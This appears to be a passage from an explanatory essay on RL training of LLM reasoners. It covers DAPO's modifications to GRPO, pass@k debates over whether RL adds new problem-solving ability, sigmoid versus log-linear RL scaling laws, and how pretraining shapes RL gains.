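Yu and colleagues began with ordinary GRPO and reached only 30% on AIME, well short of DeepSeek's 47%. They suspected that the January *DeepSeek-R1* had omitted important details. They then added five changes, one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% | |
| Ignore responses that hit the length cap | 36% | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
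| Penalise very long responses gradually | 41% | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% | 1 |
| Replace questions with uniform results | 50% | 8 |

The largest gain came from the last change, which Yu and colleagues call dynamic sampling. A question contributes nothing to the update if all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, so DAPO discards such questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, all 16 responses will be wrong in about 44% of groups. As the model improves, more questions have 16 correct responses instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), a later paper on this technique, describes the missing updates as a cause of unstable training.

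Two of the changes concern the cap on response length. Yu and colleagues first left responses cut short by the cap out of the update, so that training no longer penalised sound but unfinished reasoning. This made training much more stable. They then added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, and left the lower one at 0.2, to keep the model trying different approaches. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, but a token at 0.9 has no effective limit because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Common choices can therefore become dominant while rare ones barely grow, and in the early runs the responses to some questions became nearly identical.

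Their suspicion about missing details was at least partly right. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clipping value of 10 for the first RL stage of R1 and warns that a low value can degrade performance. At that setting, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.11. DeepSeek doesn't give the value for its Qwen-32B run, but a similar value could explain part of the gap between 30% and 47%.

Giving every token equal weight removes the division by each response's length. This change raised the score by only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept it because training became more stable and length grew in a healthier way. Responses still grew longer without the division, so it cannot be the only cause of length growth in large runs.

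The individual gains are rough estimates. The smaller ones amount to less than one AIME problem and could be noise, and each gain depends on which changes were already in place. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached a similar score without this set of changes, so they seem to have been necessary for GRPO with Yu and colleagues' initial settings, but not for R1-Zero-style training in general.

Yu and colleagues report that checking and reflection were almost absent early in their run and appeared later. This conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' finding that the same base model showed strong reasoning behaviours from the start. Different prompts may explain the conflict. Yu and colleagues also support their claim with examples rather than counts.

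The table below sets out how far each project reproduced the three parts of DeepSeek's account.

| Project | Accuracy gain | Length growth | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TinyZero* | Reported for two arithmetic tasks | Yes | Reported to emerge |
| Xie and colleagues | Yes, 0.19 to 0.89 on puzzles | Yes, about fourfold | Present by step 10, then more frequent |
| Zeng and colleagues, ten models | All ten | Nine of ten | Large rise in some, little change in larger Qwen2.5 models |
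| Hu and colleagues | Yes, to 48.1% on AIME | Yes, unevenly | More pronounced later in training |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes, from near 0% to 50% on AIME | Yes, unevenly | Examples only, from late in training |

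## Whether the gains were new ability, and what more training buys

Most of the accuracy gains in these projects are in pass@1. Pass@1 can rise because a model has learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or because it now often gives correct answers that it used to give rarely. To tell these apart, researchers let the base model try each problem many times.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

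1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL raised that 1% chance to 60%, pass@1 on the problem would rise by 59 points, but pass@256 would rise by only 8. A large gain in pass@1 can therefore come entirely from making rare correct answers common.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

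1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six pairs contain no correct answer, and the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. When k equals n, each problem scores either 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

### Base models overtake at large k

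In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with their RL-trained versions. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The RL-trained versions came from Zeng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and the DAPO team. The six tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, with k up to 128 on most and 1,024 on AIME.

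With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RL-trained models did better than the base models, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, RL-trained models that led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 fell behind as k increased.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems within 1,024 tries, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. On MATH-500, with 128 tries, the base model solved 18 problems that the RL-trained model missed, and the RL-trained model solved five that the base model missed.

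Programming and visual reasoning gave similar results, although most of those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models. By contrast, training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses raised its whole pass@k curve. So pass@k can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

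| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. At 256 problems per step, the run went through its training set about 58 times, so much of the later gain may come from memorisation. The repetition may also explain part of the fall in pass@256. DeepSeek repeated its questions far less, so I am wary of applying this trend to R1-Zero.

 

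As further evidence that RL adds no new reasoning, they report that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's responses. This test covered only two AIME problems and averaged over every token, so a response could score well even if its one decisive step was very unlikely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* did not test R1-Zero itself. A question-and-answer page for the paper said that a comparison of R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base was under way, but the paper's November 2025 version calls this impractical because the team could generate only about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, generating 1,024 responses of 10,000 tokens for every AIME problem would take about 71 days in total.

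Instead, they tested Magistral-Medium, a Mistral model trained with RL alone from Mistral Medium 3 and roughly comparable to DeepSeek-R1. With one try per problem, it solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than its starting model, but the gap shrank steadily as the number of tries (k) grew. This is the closest available evidence on a model like R1-Zero, but it is limited because the gap has to shrink as both models approach a full score on the 30-problem test.

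In their later conference slides, Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL "rarely" expands what a model can solve. They do not claim that RL can never go beyond the base model.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that picked numbers at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries.

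Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of guessing. Guessing hardly helps in programming, where code must pass every test case, and the base models overtook the RL-trained models there too. They also removed AIME problems that looked guessable and read the correct responses to the hardest of those left. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, compared with four of six for the RL-trained model. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, although the AIME check covered very few problems.

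Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check each chain of thought several times.

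Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the RL-trained model. Under CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and on AMC 2023, an easier competition, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

The AIME 2025 result is more persuasive because the competition took place after the base model's training data cutoff. The result still depends on the checker. Wen and colleagues reviewed some of its judgements by hand, but a checker trained on R1-style reasoning could mark a terse, correct solution as incomplete.

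They also explain why a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, and in a large group the average GRPO advantage is about +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. Training then favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. This works only while correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, and it does not require any reasoning that the base model lacked. In their own run, many correct answers to easy training questions still came from flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

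*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes another measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's responses are correct. At τ = 0.5, a problem solved 1% of the time is not counted. This excludes lucky guesses but also rare, genuine solutions, so Cover@τ measures reliability more than the limits of what a model can do.

The other main reply is that earlier experiments trained for too short a time on too narrow a set of tasks. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, trained for longer, roughly 2,100 steps, on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns after RL but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from longer training shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance stagnated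 or even began to fall.

### Coverage can grow or shrink

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both outcomes in one set of experiments, reported in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. They also trained a second Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming ones.

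The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, both measures rose. Qwen's pass@1 went from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%, although it had trained only on mathematics. Adding the programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a programming test.

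Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can produce both outcomes. Three invented problems illustrate this:

| Problem | Base model, 1 try | Base model, 256 tries | After RL, 1 try | After RL, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 92% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 92% | 0.01% | 3% |
| C | 0.01% | 3% | 1% | 92% |

On a test made up of A and B, pass@1 rises from 1% to 30% while pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. On a test made up of problems like C, both measures rise. Both results can occur without the model gaining a new strategy.

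They also used a language model to sort responses to 240 questions by strategy. RL reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. The base model may still have been capable of those strategies, since 16 samples have about a 44% chance of missing a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time.

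The papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. In mathematics, much of the gain in pass@1 comes from more frequent correct answers on problems the base model could already sometimes solve, and coverage at large k often falls. Coverage can grow on tasks where the base model almost never succeeds.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a new ability. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reports that its model, also trained with RL, solved four AIME problems that the starting model failed in 64 tries. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, it solved three of them within 1,024 tries and the fourth after 5,120. Someone who asks only once is very unlikely to get a solution that rare, so RL has added something useful. But these results are poor evidence that RL can discover methods that earlier training never supplied.

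AI models also solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, but a proof alone does not show whether the ability to find it came from RL. Determining that would require a comparison with the base model.

### From a training curve to a scaling law

R1-Zero's accuracy curve plots accuracy against training steps, so it is not a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training. Steps take more compute as responses grow. A step with 512 responses generates about 256,000 tokens if each response is 500 tokens long, and about 5.1 million if each is 10,000. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten, and its early part may not show where. DeepSeek and Moonshot each published too few runs to show how much the curve depends on the training settings.

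Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on a more systematic study. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted it to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

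Suppose R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The table compares this sigmoid with a *log-linear* law that has the same value and slope at 10,000 GPU-hours. A log-linear law adds the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

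Under the sigmoid, increasing training from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, but the next 900,000 GPU-hours add only about 3. A training method with a ceiling of 0.7 would reach 0.65 at 100,000 GPU-hours, more than the original method could reach with any amount of compute.

The largest test of the formula was a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run closely followed the prediction. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. These forecasts are good, but they extend the fitted range by less than a factor of three. The models had also been through SFT before RL, unlike R1-Zero.

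The ceiling depended on the method. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio ρ in the update. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Length penalties and the way GRPO normalises advantages mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones, so a short comparison can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

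Several 2026 papers use log-linear laws instead. Cheng and colleagues fitted both log-linear and sigmoid laws to their Qwen runs up to step 200, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were highly reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run began to level off, as the sigmoid predicts. Such tests can't easily separate the two laws, probably because the curves are still so close at twice the compute, where the examples in the table above differ by less than half a point. Neither result justifies a forecast at ten or a hundred times the compute.

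### How pretraining changes the return

How much RL improves a model also depends on the model it starts from. In July 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using small models trained on chess games so that they could vary both pretraining and post-training. They trained each model with SFT on example reasoning, then with RL on chess puzzles.

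Models that predicted human games better after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The best share of compute for RL grew with the total compute budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. When RL started early from a weak model, the extra RL could not make up for the missing pretraining.

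RL raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models, and more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A move with a probability just under 5% would still appear at least once in 16 tries more than half the time, so the model may already have been able to find many of these moves before RL.

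Shen and colleagues found the same relationship between pretraining and RL gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.2-3B gained more from RL after extra mathematical pretraining. But DeepSeek-V3-Base is hundreds of times larger than any of these models, and no one has published a similar set of runs at its scale.
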